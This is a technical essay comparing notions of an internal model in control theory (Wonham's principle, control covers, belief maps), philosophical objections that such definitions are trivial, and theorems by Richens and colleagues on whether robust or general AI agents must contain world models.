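An immersion is a simulation relation in which each exosystem state has exactly one partner. The idle counter shows that a simulation relation can exist without an immersion. If we pair each state of the signal with all three counter readings, every step matches, but no map that respects the dynamics can assign a single reading to each state. Inclusion of trajectories is weaker than simulation. The two machines have the same possible runs, but the one in which a hidden flaw settles the outcome at the start cannot simulate the other.

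Neither a homomorphic image without a readout nor trajectory inclusion implies the other. The flipping bit is an image of the signal but cannot generate d. Controller A with the idle counter generates every exosystem signal, but no homomorphism maps the exosystem to the controller's states.

### Supervisors and undefined comparisons

For deterministic automata in which every event is always possible, quotients and homomorphic images are the same. But quotients and control covers, the sets of classes used in supervisor reduction, do not imply each other. In the small factory, merging all six rows into one class gives a quotient but not a control cover, because some rows forbid machine 1 from starting while others allow it. Conversely, the two-state supervisor for the electric door comes from a control cover but is not an image of the full supervisor, because "no power" belongs to both of its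 classes. *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?* (2016) shows that the same construction works for supervisors that observe only some of the events.

Every control cover does, however, give a consistent set of beliefs. We can read each state of the small supervisor as the belief that the full one is in some state of the corresponding class. For any event, the successors of those states lie together in the next class, which is the consistency condition for belief maps. The door's supervisor then has overlapping beliefs, like the thermostat. (Virgo and colleagues' theorem assumes a deterministic environment, but they expect the extension to environments with several possible next states to be straightforward.)

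Belief maps are therefore the weakest of these notions. An image or a control cover directly implies a belief map. A controller that has a model in the linear or trajectory-based sense also has a belief map if it can hold the error at zero, because the joint states from which the error stays at zero form a regulating set.

Other comparisons have no answer because the settings differ:

- The thermostat and the factory's supervisor have no matrix, so asking whether they contain an exosystem's modes makes no sense.
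- Wonham's copy and Baltieri and colleagues' image of an autonomous system need a unique next state, which a factory with several possible events does not provide.
- Trajectory inclusion refers to signals at an error of exactly zero, which the thermostat's task never mentions.

The table compares the notions as their main theorems use them.

| Notion | What is modelled | Direction of the map | Loss of detail allowed | States on which it holds | Robustness assumed? | Who chooses the map |
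|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated modes | Exosystem | Exosystem to controller | Duplicates of a mode | All, since it concerns the matrix | Yes | Nobody; the settled loop fixes it |
| Isomorphic copy | Exosystem | Exosystem to controller | None | Attractor | Only in Wonham's Assertion 2 | Nobody; the settled loop fixes it |
| Homomorphic image | Closed loop or exosystem | Modelled system to controller | Any, down to a single state | Attractor | No | The loop fixes it in the theorems; the definition allows others |
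| Quotient from a control cover | Closed loop, as far as the specification requires | Full supervisor to classes, sometimes several per state | Whatever decisions and markings do not need | States of the full supervisor | No | Designer |
| Trajectory inclusion | Exosystem's signals | None; it compares two sets | All internal states, but no signals | Trajectories with zero error | No | Nobody; the analyst chooses the variables |
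| Consistent belief map | Observer's choice | Controller to sets of outside states | Any, up to complete ignorance | All controller states, though some beliefs may be empty | No | Observer |

### What each assumption buys

In general, weaker assumptions about the regulator lead to weaker notions of model. Removing the assumptions of the set-theoretic theorems one at a time shows this most clearly, because at each stage there is an example that meets the remaining assumptions but lacks the stronger kind of model.

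- With detectability and all the other assumptions, the controller holds an exact copy of the exosystem.
- Without detectability, it is still an image of the exosystem. The one-bit controller is such an image and not a copy.
- Without the assumption that each exosystem state belongs to exactly one joint state, the controller is still an image of the whole loop. Controller A with the idle counter is such an image, but not an image of the exosystem.
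- If the controller need not run by itself in the target set, only the belief map is left. The thermostat has one and is not an image.

In the linear theory the trade can be expressed in numbers. *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* considers a controller that has to tolerate only a given class of plants, and counts the copies it needs of each mode. Let the vector a describe how strongly the mode appears in each of the p reference signals, and let P be the plant's response at that frequency. If P is invertible for every plant in the class, the input that a plant needs is P⁻¹a, and the number of copies is

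σ = dimension of the space spanned by P⁻¹a for all plants P in the class.

No controller of the type considered can manage with fewer, and the paper constructs controllers that need no more.

In the earlier example with two outputs, the required inputs are in the proportion (1/g1, 1/g2). If the gains always change together, every such vector is a multiple of (1, 1) and σ is 1. If g1 stays at 1 and g2 can change from 1 to 1.2, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1/1.2) span a plane, and σ is 2. The paper applies its method to a laboratory process with five water tanks, where the uncertainty comes from unknown valve positions. Locatelli and Schiavoni studied a finite set of plants but still needed all p copies because, as the paper explains, their controller also had to tolerate small changes around each plant.

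Different assumptions strengthen the conclusion in different ways, so the versions don't fall along a single scale. Robustness determines where the model has to be and how many copies the controller needs, but it adds no detail about the outside world. Detectability adds that detail, and so does a task that requires a different response to every exosystem state. Sontag's theorem assumes signal detection in place of both robustness and the division into plant and controller, and the generator it guarantees may be spread over the whole system.

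*The Algorithmic Regulator* assumes still less structure, requiring neither linearity, nor a division between exosystem and plant, nor a particular place where the regulator acts. It concludes that the data favour positive mutual algorithmic information between world and regulator, meaning that the shortest program describing both is shorter than the shortest separate programs combined. Weaker assumptions again give a weaker notion of model, since shared information need not take the form of matching dynamics. Mutual algorithmic information is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, so it cannot be used to determine whether a controller as small as A or B contains a model.

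The conclusion of Virgo and colleagues' theorem is equivalent to its assumption. The converse of Wonham's theorem is false, because controller A still copies the signal's dynamics at zero error when the gain makes its loop unstable.

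## Do the definitions find models in systems that use none?

Scientists often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem or the internal model principle as proof that a brain or a robot needs a model of its world. Thobani collects examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. In 2013, for instance, Seligman, Railton and two colleagues used the good regulator theorem to argue that the brain must have a model of its environment. They meant a model that can simulate possible futures, which Conant and Ashby's mapping from states to actions cannot do. If Thobani's 2024 objection in *Synthese* is right, neither result is evidence for the kind of model these scientists have in mind.

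Philosophers call this a triviality argument. Someone who accepts such an argument can replace the definition, give up the concept, or concede that it covers far more than people thought. Thobani wants to replace the definition.

He argues against Conant and Ashby by imagining a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. The putter then counts as a model of the hole, because Conant and Ashby's definition allows a model to be constant.

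Wonham's definition excludes the putter. Thobani reduces the definition to two criteria: the controller's present state determines its next state, and an injective function, one that never sends two inputs to the same output, maps exosystem states to controller states. A counterexample has to be a system that follows the outside world in full detail but uses no model. Such a system would also count against Conant and Ashby's weaker definition.

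### A spring that follows the ground

Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with front suspension. The ground under the wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The exosystem's state is the ground's height H and the change ΔH to the next height. At each step ΔH halves, or becomes zero if its size is already below 0.1. Starting from H = 0 and ΔH = 0.8, the height goes through 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55 and then stays at 1.55. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level, which happens when ΔH = 0.

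Thobani stipulates that each height of the ground gives the spring a different length. The length and its change then copy the ground's state exactly, and both criteria hold. But the length is only an effect of the ground's height, and the spring doesn't use it to predict the ground. No one can run the spring offline to simulate the terrain either, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

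The example has weak points. On a real plateau the spring bears the same load at any altitude, so its length would not reveal the height. The frame becomes level only because the ground does. Wonham also requires zero error in every joint state of the attractor, which has one joint state for each exosystem state. This requirement fails for every state in which ΔH is not zero. Counting only level ground as the exosystem satisfies the assumptions, but the spring then copies only a constant. So it is doubtful that the theorem applies to a bicycle on uneven ground. Thobani's point about the definition still holds, because the spring as he describes it meets the two criteria whether or not the theorem applies.

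Controller B cannot run offline either, because it comes to rest without its input. It avoids these difficulties, since at a gain of 1 it meets all of Wonham's assumptions for a signal that keeps changing.

One could exclude both systems by requiring that the outside world not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Controller A, which receives only the error, passes this test. Thobani replies that scientists who cite the principle would then have to check whether the brain is insulated in this way, and they generally don't. More seriously, he thinks that some systems would pass the stricter test and still use no model.

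### A rock that keeps time with the waves

Suppose high and low waves alternate on a beach, one at each time step. The wave at time 0 hits a rock. If the wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock, because it changes regularly and never returns to an earlier state. The rock's location and its radioactivity together determine whether the present wave is high or low.

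| Rock's location | Wave at even times | Wave at odd times |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High | Low |
| Seabed | Low | High |

Thobani now merges all the rock states that ever occur with a high wave into one class, and all those that occur with a low wave into another. The two classes alternate in step with the waves, so the rock meets both criteria, even though the waves stopped affecting it after time 0. The same method works for any deterministic exosystem and any object with a clock and a lasting trace of the exosystem's starting state, because that state and the elapsed time determine the exosystem's present state.

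Thobani argues that to predict the waves from the rock, a person would need a way to recognise the two classes without looking at the waves, and that a list of their members would be infinitely long because the clock never repeats. This seems too strong for this rock, since she only has to work out whether the time is even or odd. With a more complicated exosystem, however, she would have to start from the recorded initial state and apply the exosystem's update map once for every tick of the clock. Her calculation would then contain the model, and the rock would supply only the time and the initial state.

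The merging also makes Wonham's theorem applicable. Harwood, who wrote about the principle during a fellowship in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what makes something an agent), retells the example with a clock that records only "even" or "odd". This rock still has four states, while the waves have two. Each wave therefore occurs with two different rock states, in two separate cycles, and neither cycle attracts every trajectory. Controller A had the same problem because its idle counter alternates between 0 and 1. The theorem applies only after the analyst merges "even, beach" with "odd, seabed", and the only reason to merge them is that they occur with the same wave. Requiring the analyst to settle the controller's states before looking at the exosystem would exclude the rock.

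### Any system, any computation

Thobani adapts this construction from a debate about computation. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system, even a rock, implements every computational model at once. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel reconstructs their argument from the simple mapping account. On this account, a system implements a computational model if someone can group the system's microscopic states into types and pair those types with the model's states so that the system's transitions match the model's.

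Such a grouping is easy to find. A rock in the sun passes through a long series of different microscopic states. If we label them 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on, the rock implements a counter with four states, which is also an exact copy of the four-state signal. With other labels, it implements something else. This works for any object that passes through enough different states.

If this were all that implementing a computation involved, statements about computation would predict and explain very little. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that sorts lists slowly because it runs one sorting algorithm rather than a faster one. That explanation fails if the laptop runs every sorting algorithm at once.

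Philosophers have proposed several constraints on which mappings are permitted. Some require the mapping to hold in counterfactual cases as well as actual ones, or to follow the system's causal structure or mechanisms. Others require the states to represent something, carry information, form natural groups or serve a practical purpose. Several of these constraints would exclude Thobani's rock. The counterfactual one would, for example, because the rock's state would have been the same if the waves had changed their rhythm at time 5. But Curtis-Trudel notes that no constraint has clearly prevailed over the others.

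He himself accepts that the mappings exist but denies that they make computation trivial. A pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards and 1 if we count packs, but nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Similarly, a circuit whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1, and "or" if it stands for 0. Once an engineer has fixed the labels, which function the circuit computes is a matter of fact.

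This reply also applies to internal models, and it answers the rock example. The designer of controller A describes its state by the two numbers it stores, for reasons unrelated to proving a theorem about models. Once those labels are fixed, the settled loop determines the map from exosystem to controller, and that map can fail to be a copy, as it does for an integrator facing the four-state signal. The reply doesn't answer the spring example, because the spring's length is already an obvious way to describe its state.

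### Predictions that an agent can use

Thobani's remedy adds a condition about use. He suggests that in a genuine model, some variables make predictions that represent variables of the target system, and an agent can use those predictions to succeed at a task. Whether something is a model therefore depends partly on who is using it.

Thobani also doesn't insist that a model must be able to run entirely without input. Even a controller that runs by itself at zero error receives corrections when it goes off course, and he thinks a weaker degree of independence may be enough. The table applies these ideas to four systems. Its last column follows Thobani for the first two and extends his proposal to the others.

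| System | Meets Wonham's two criteria? | Keeps in step without input? | Does its state guide successful action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle spring | Yes, as stipulated | No | No |
| Rock | Only after merging | Yes | No |
| Controller B, gain 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Controller A, gain 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Controller A plausibly has a genuine model in Thobani's sense. When the error is zero, its stored pair determines the next value of the disturbance, and one step later the controller outputs exactly that value to cancel the disturbance. The integrator in the cruise control would also qualify, although it can predict only that the slope will stay the same.

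But the proposal leaves "use" rather vague. A compressed spring pushes back with a force that depends on its length, and this force cushions the rider. Someone could argue that the spring's state guides its action just as A's stored numbers guide its output. To answer this, Thobani would have to explain what makes a state a prediction and not just a cause of what happens next. He presents the proposal as a first suggestion and hopes for a new principle that would establish when an agent needs a genuine model.

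Enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's interaction with its surroundings, would reject Thobani's condition. Some of them hold that a controller's dynamics and actions can be a model without representing anything. He replies that they then need another way to keep their notion of a model from becoming trivial.

### Assumptions that amount to the conclusion

Another objection applies even if Wonham's definition of a model is acceptable. If we simply assume that the map γ, which reads off the controller's state, is injective on the attractor X\*, Wonham's theorem shows only that dynamics can be copied along an injective map. Under that assumption, each controller state c that occurs on X\* belongs to exactly one joint state x, so the rule αC(c) = γ(α(x)) from Wonham's proof copies the loop's dynamics onto the controller's states. The same construction works for any injective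 map. If someone names the four states of the signal north, east, south and west, the construction gives the names an update rule that makes them an exact copy of the signal.

Wonham derives injectivity from the feedback condition and detectability rather than assuming it. The converse also holds. If γ is injective on X\*, any two joint states in X\* with the same controller state are identical, so both conditions hold automatically. The two conditions together are therefore equivalent to injectivity on the attractor. Perfect regulation contributes only by placing the attractor inside the target set, where the feedback condition holds by assumption.

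A reader of *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Harwood, who wrote the post, largely agreed and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they work properly.

This is a good answer for loops like controller A's. An engineer can see from the wiring that the controller receives only the error, and can test whether different disturbances lead to different stored values, without looking for a copy of the exosystem. She can then use the theorem to infer that the copy is there. This is useful even if the conditions she checked are mathematically equivalent to that conclusion, because they can be easier to verify.

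*Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) reviews systems whose response to a repeated stimulus fades. The simplest mechanism in the review contains no internal model of the stimulus, a train of pulses. The paper conjectures that rejecting the pulses perfectly would require such a model, but notes that substantial partial rejection is enough for organisms and can even be an advantage. Wonham's theorem assumes perfect regulation, so it doesn't show that an organism with only partial rejection has a model. Scientists who apply the principle to brains would first have to show that brains regulate perfectly.

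### Harwood's seven improvements

Harwood asks whether the principle could serve as a selection theorem, a result that infers a system's structure from the behaviour it was selected for. He accepts Wonham's proof and likes that the controller models how its environment changes, which Conant and Ashby's regulator does not. But he lists seven changes the principle would need before it could show that agents contain world models. The second column of the table compares his list with other versions of the principle and of the good regulator theorem.

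| Harwood's improvement | Where something like it already exists |
|---|---|
| Let the controller react to the world while regulation succeeds | Belief maps |
| Require changes in the world to cause changes in the model | Linear version, through the error signal |
| Make the conditions harder to satisfy | Linear version, through robustness |
| Require a model of bad states as well as good ones | Linear version, for the exosystem but not the plant |
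| Describe how the controller steers towards better states | Wentworth's repaired theorem, for degrees of success only |
| Allow randomness | Conant and Ashby's theorem |
| Represent the controller's actions explicitly | Belief maps; Conant and Ashby's theorem |

No single version combines all seven, and Harwood says that several overlap. His example for the causal requirement is a pair of clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. If both show the right time, each is an exact copy of the other, but moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other. Thobani's rock has the same defect after time 0. Controller A doesn't, because if the disturbance jumps to a different point in its cycle, the error becomes nonzero and brings A back into sync within two steps.

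The requirement to model bad states as well as good ones is more demanding than it may look. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of how an environment would respond to any actions from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If the readings are wrong one time in ten, and k is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s read since the last toss, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9^k to 1.

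An agent that could leave the bit alone indefinitely might reach any whole number k, so a model that covers all possible actions needs infinitely many states. The controller in the example takes at most three readings before it tosses the coin again, so k stays between −3 and 3 and a finite model of the interaction is enough. A theorem about what happens while a controller succeeds can therefore establish only the smaller model. It gives no reason to think the controller could predict the effects of actions it never takes.

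### How much a controller reveals

Some replies to the triviality worry treat having a model as a matter of degree. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a range of internal models in organisms, from full models that an organism can use for prediction and control to models that are only implicit in its body or its habits of action. Simple organisms may need only the implicit kind.

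One way to measure the degree is by how much an analyst could learn about the whole loop from the controller. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* describes a talk that takes a similar approach to the principle, deducing information about a system from its controller's behaviour. Suppose the analyst knows the four joint states on an attractor and which controller state follows each of them, but not which joint state follows. Without the information about the controller, 4⁴ = 256 update maps are possible.

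- For a controller with one state, all 256 remain possible.
- For the one-bit controller that matches |d|, each joint state has two possible successors, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps.
- For controller A, only the true map remains.

This measure puts the golf putter and the doorstop at the bottom of the scale, which explains why calling them models seems empty. But it doesn't answer Thobani's main examples. The spring, as he describes it, determines the ground's state completely, and the rock with merged states does the same for the waves, so both are as informative as controller A. They differ from A in whether they can run without input and whether anything uses them, and the number of remaining maps measures neither.

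Virgo and colleagues accept a very broad notion of model. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. Virgo and colleagues' theorem assigns a model even to these agents, though an observer may reject a valid interpretation as useless. Systems with only trivial models are therefore not counterexamples to the theorem. This broad notion also means accepting Thobani's point about evidence. If every good regulator, even a doorstop, has a model in this sense, then learning that a brain regulates well gives no reason to expect that it can simulate possible futures.

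## Which notion could show that robust AI systems must hold world models?

AI researchers who argue that a capable system needs a world model mean something that a simple object such as a doorstop could not have, but they use the term in several ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that include predictive models of how a situation changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. A narrower sense is more useful for comparison with the internal model principle. In this sense, a world model is information inside an agent from which someone could predict the effects of actions on the agent's environment.

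### Four claims in one

Even in this sense, "robust AI systems must hold world models" can mean four different things. Suppose a robot has learned to deliver parcels in an office building.

- Information beyond the goal: the robot carries information that its deliveries do not require, such as where the corridors it never uses lead.
- Validity outside success: the information still gives correct predictions when the robot is lost, or after someone has locked a door.
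- Location in the system: the information is in the robot's memory or weights, and the person who interprets them does not supply it.
- Use: the robot selects its movements by means of this information.

The table shows which of these each definition of a model guarantees, for a system that meets the assumptions of the corresponding theorem.

| Notion of model | Information beyond the goal | Validity outside success | Location in the system | Use |
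|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated modes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Isomorphic copy | Yes, through detectability | No | No | No |
| Homomorphic image | No | No | No | No |
| Control cover | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Trajectory inclusion | No | No | No | No |
| Belief map | No | No | Partly | No |

Replicated modes are the best candidate because the linear theorem concerns the controller's own matrix, and the controller's output depends on that matrix. If an engineer removed the oscillation from controller A, which receives only the error, A could no longer cancel the four-state signal. The matrix is also the same whether or not the error is zero, so A recovers after the disturbance jumps. But A's model becomes wrong when the disturbance's period changes.

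Wonham's isomorphic copy includes every detail of the exosystem, even those the task doesn't need, but only because detectability requires it. The copy is guaranteed only on the attractor. Controller B, which measures the disturbance, loses the copy when its input stops, and Thobani's rock doesn't use the copy even after an analyst has merged the rock's states. A control cover only partly reflects what a supervisor uses, because the supervisor may keep distinctions that affect none of its decisions. With belief maps, the dynamics limit which interpretations are consistent, but an observer still chooses the goal and the boundary.

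A's model also differs from a world model in what it describes. It describes the disturbance but contains nothing about the plant's gain, so nobody could use it to predict what would happen if A doubled its output. A world model in the AI sense has to support this kind of prediction.

### The principle's assumptions in a trained system

Wonham's theorem could still apply to trained AI systems if they met its assumptions. Most AI systems would not meet them all, but a network that learned to cancel a steady hum, with only the remaining sound as its input, might.

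Training usually reduces average error, but the theorem requires the error to be exactly zero. A robot that delivers 98 out of 100 parcels correctly is useful, but it has not achieved perfect regulation. Andrews and colleagues' approximate version relaxes this requirement, but its conclusion is correspondingly weaker. Event regulation seems closer to the robot's task, but it has no general theorem yet.

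The theorem also requires the controller to run without outside input while regulation succeeds. Neither the robot nor a chatbot meets this requirement, because the robot steers by its camera all the way down the corridor, even when nothing is wrong, and a chatbot's next internal state depends on what the user types next. Like a thermostat that works within a tolerance, they succeed by continuing to react to the outside world.

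The exosystem has to be fixed and autonomous. But people in a building step aside when a robot approaches, and a chatbot's answer changes what the user types next, so neither environment is autonomous. An analyst could treat the robot and the building together as one autonomous system, but then only Baltieri and colleagues' whole-loop theorem would apply, and the "model" it guarantees could consist largely of the robot's model of itself. Moving the robot to a new building would also change the outside dynamics, which even the robust version of the principle holds fixed.

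Finally, training does not reward a network for registering distinctions that never affect its score, such as the colour of the doors, so detectability often fails. It fails completely for a network that computes each command from the current camera image and stores nothing. Even if the network's momentary activity counted as its state, the current input alone would determine that state at every step.

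### One attempt or many

Control theorists and AI researchers also mean different things by "robust". Controller A works for any gain between 0 and 2 without representing the gain, because it can act, receive the error and correct itself.

Suppose instead that a controller has a single attempt to cancel a disturbance of 1, so feedback comes too late to help. It receives the gain as an input and must output about 0.83 if the gain is 1.2, or 1.25 if the gain is 0.8. A controller that does this correctly for every gain must in some way contain the relation between its output and the result.

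In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about agents in this position. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. A causal Bayesian network describes the environment, using a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network also predicts what happens if someone intervenes to set a variable's value.

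A *local intervention* changes one variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The simplest kind is setting the variable by hand. Richens and Everitt allow any random mixture of local interventions. The agent is told which mixture is in force and has to decide without practice under the new conditions. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

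The theorem covers almost all environments in which the decision does not change the variables that determine the utility. If the agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility, including variables it never observes.

### Reading probabilities from a change of mind

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to say whether a lawn is wet or dry, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. With the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet with probability 0.8. An observer wants to find this number from the agent's answers alone.

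The observer mixes two interventions. With probability q, someone turns the sprinkler on. Otherwise, someone covers the lawn so that it stays dry. The agent knows q but not which intervention took place. The expected score is 0.8q for answering "wet" and 1 − 0.8q for answering "dry", so an optimal agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 0.625. If p is the unknown probability, the switch comes at q = 1/(2p), so the observer can calculate p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

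If the same procedure with the sprinkler off gave 0.6, the observer would also know that the sprinkler affects the lawn. In the general proof, the observer repeats such steps for one variable after another, working backwards from the direct causes of the utility. The observer has to know the utility function and the list of variables in advance.

A suboptimal agent may change its answer too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, the change can come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate of p lies between about 0.76 and 0.84. With a regret of at most 0.01, the error falls to about 0.008. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the worst error in each probability grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Causal links that are weak compared with the regret may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove a converse,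 that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with known effects, and who must judge their risks without experimenting on them. The theorem implies that a doctor who does this well after every such move has learned how the relevant diseases, symptoms and treatments affect each other.

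The theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This excludes most control problems, including cruise control, where the throttle changes the speed. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

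"Almost all environments" excludes finely tuned exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only how widely the utility varies and not its average, no optimal decision depends on it. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, far more than anyone tests in practice. Richens and Everitt think robustness to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

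This theorem supports validity outside success better than any version of the internal model principle does, because the recovered model predicts the effects of interventions. It also partly establishes information beyond the goal. The lawn agent is scored only on "wet" or "dry", but its answers reveal how the sprinkler affects the lawn, though nothing about variables that don't affect its score.

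### Many goals in one fixed world

An agent can also be general by achieving many goals in one environment whose rules stay fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of generality. Unlike the 2024 theorem, its theorem covers agents whose actions change the state of the environment.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, called transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state, and never chooses at random. It accepts goals made of sub-goals in sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and goals that offer a choice between sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

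The theorem assumes that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.5 is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. To recover this number, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to return to the closed door and push 50 times, but the door must open at most k times for one goal and more than k times for the other. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals, for example a push for "at most k" and a wait for "more than k". The observer records this action for each value of k.

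The best agent chooses "more than k" for small k and "at most k" for large k. The probability of at most 14 openings is about 0.45, so the agent still chooses "more than 14". The probability of at most 15 is about 0.57, so the agent switches at k = 15. The observer divides this switching point by the number of pushes and gets 15/50 = 0.3.

An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse goal as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In this example, it can then switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues prove a bound for all cases. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate,

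|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push counts as two sub-goals, and the first action adds one more, so n is 101 here and the bound is about 0.09. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 from an agent that performs this badly, the observer would need goals of depth 8,401, or 4,200 pushes.

The absolute error shrinks for rare events, but it can be large compared with the event's probability. If the door opened on 1 per cent of pushes, the error bound at depth 101 would be about 0.02, twice the true probability. The agent could treat the door as impossible to open and still meet the required standard. An agent that performs better, or handles longer sequences, must have more accurate information.

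### Agents that need no such model

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Its choices show at most which action is best for each immediate goal. The same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability of any particular outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. For instance, an agent that always pulls the better of two levers does not need to know how good either lever is.

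The theorem also implies nothing about ordinary regulators. The cruise control runs for hours, but its only goal is zero error, and it can't be given another, such as a particular sequence of speeds and throttle settings. An agent has to handle a varied set of goals before its choices can reveal the environment's dynamics. This matches Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in which the variety of tasks determined how much information the regulator had to store.

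An agent that meets the standard can still lack causal information. Suppose each state records whether a lamp is on and whether the room is bright, and both change within the same time step. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp lights the room or a light sensor controls the lamp. An agent can therefore plan perfectly without knowing which is true, as long as nobody covers the lamp or disconnects the sensor. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

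The 2025 theorem supports validity outside success in one respect, because the recovered model covers every state and action, including actions the agent would avoid. But the model need not hold after the environment changes, and the 2024 theorem is stronger in that case.

Whether the information goes beyond the goal is more debatable. It goes beyond any single goal, but the goals in the proof are close to direct questions about how often a transition occurs, and an agent that does well at all of them must have the answers in some form. Much of the conclusion is therefore already contained in the assumption that the agent is competent. This assumption is still more useful than assuming an injective map from the world to the controller, because an experimenter can measure competence without looking inside the agent. The proof also needs only a small set of simple goals for each transition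 probability.

### Where the information is

Both theorems do better than belief maps at locating the model in the agent. The 2025 procedure is the same for every agent and environment of the required kind. Once someone has named the states and actions, its only input is the agent's policy, which is the action the agent chooses for each history and goal, so an observer cannot adjust the interpretation to fit one agent.

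Richens and colleagues contrast their 2025 theorem with older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's theorem, which assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. An observer might assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, which need not have learned anything. Similarly, Virgo and colleagues' definition lets an observer attribute a model of an imaginary plant to controller A. The 2025 theorem instead recovers the true transition probabilities, within the error bound.

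But the policy is very large. To find one probability, the observer has to compare the agent's responses to as many as 50 different goals. Richens and colleagues infer that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its actions depend on them. This holds for its activations across all goals taken together. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations need to contain only what determines its next action, and the rest of the world model may be spread through its weights.

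In both theorems, the agent is also told either the intervention in force or the goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops this assumption. The agent receives only its own history of observations and actions, and it has to succeed across a family of environments, so any information about which environment it is in must be in its memory. This makes the claim about location more specific. The setting is also closer to that of controller A, which is not told the phase of the disturbance.

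*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information to compute a model.

Hidden states limit what any such result can establish. No task can require an agent to know about differences in the hidden state that never affect what it observes or has to achieve. At best, the agent's behaviour can reveal everything about the hidden state except these differences. Controller A, for example, tracked only the sum of the two identical oscillators.

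### Tests on simulated and trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average absolute error in the recovered probabilities.

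| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Deeper goals reduced it much more for experienced agents than for inexperienced ones, presumably because an agent with wrong expectations gives wrong answers however precise the questions are. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the procedure still recovered much of the environment's dynamics.

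How good these numbers are depends on which outcomes the average includes. Guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of at least 0.2 if the average includes only outcomes that can occur. If it includes all 20 states, the same guess would give 0.05, which only the more experienced agents beat.

A more important limitation is that each agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from its experience. The procedure used only the agent's choices, not that model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour when there is one, but it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

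Richens and Everitt ran a similar test of their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables. Even at fairly high regret, the procedure identified the causal structure much more accurately than guessing did. Again, this tests the recovery method, not the contents of a trained network.

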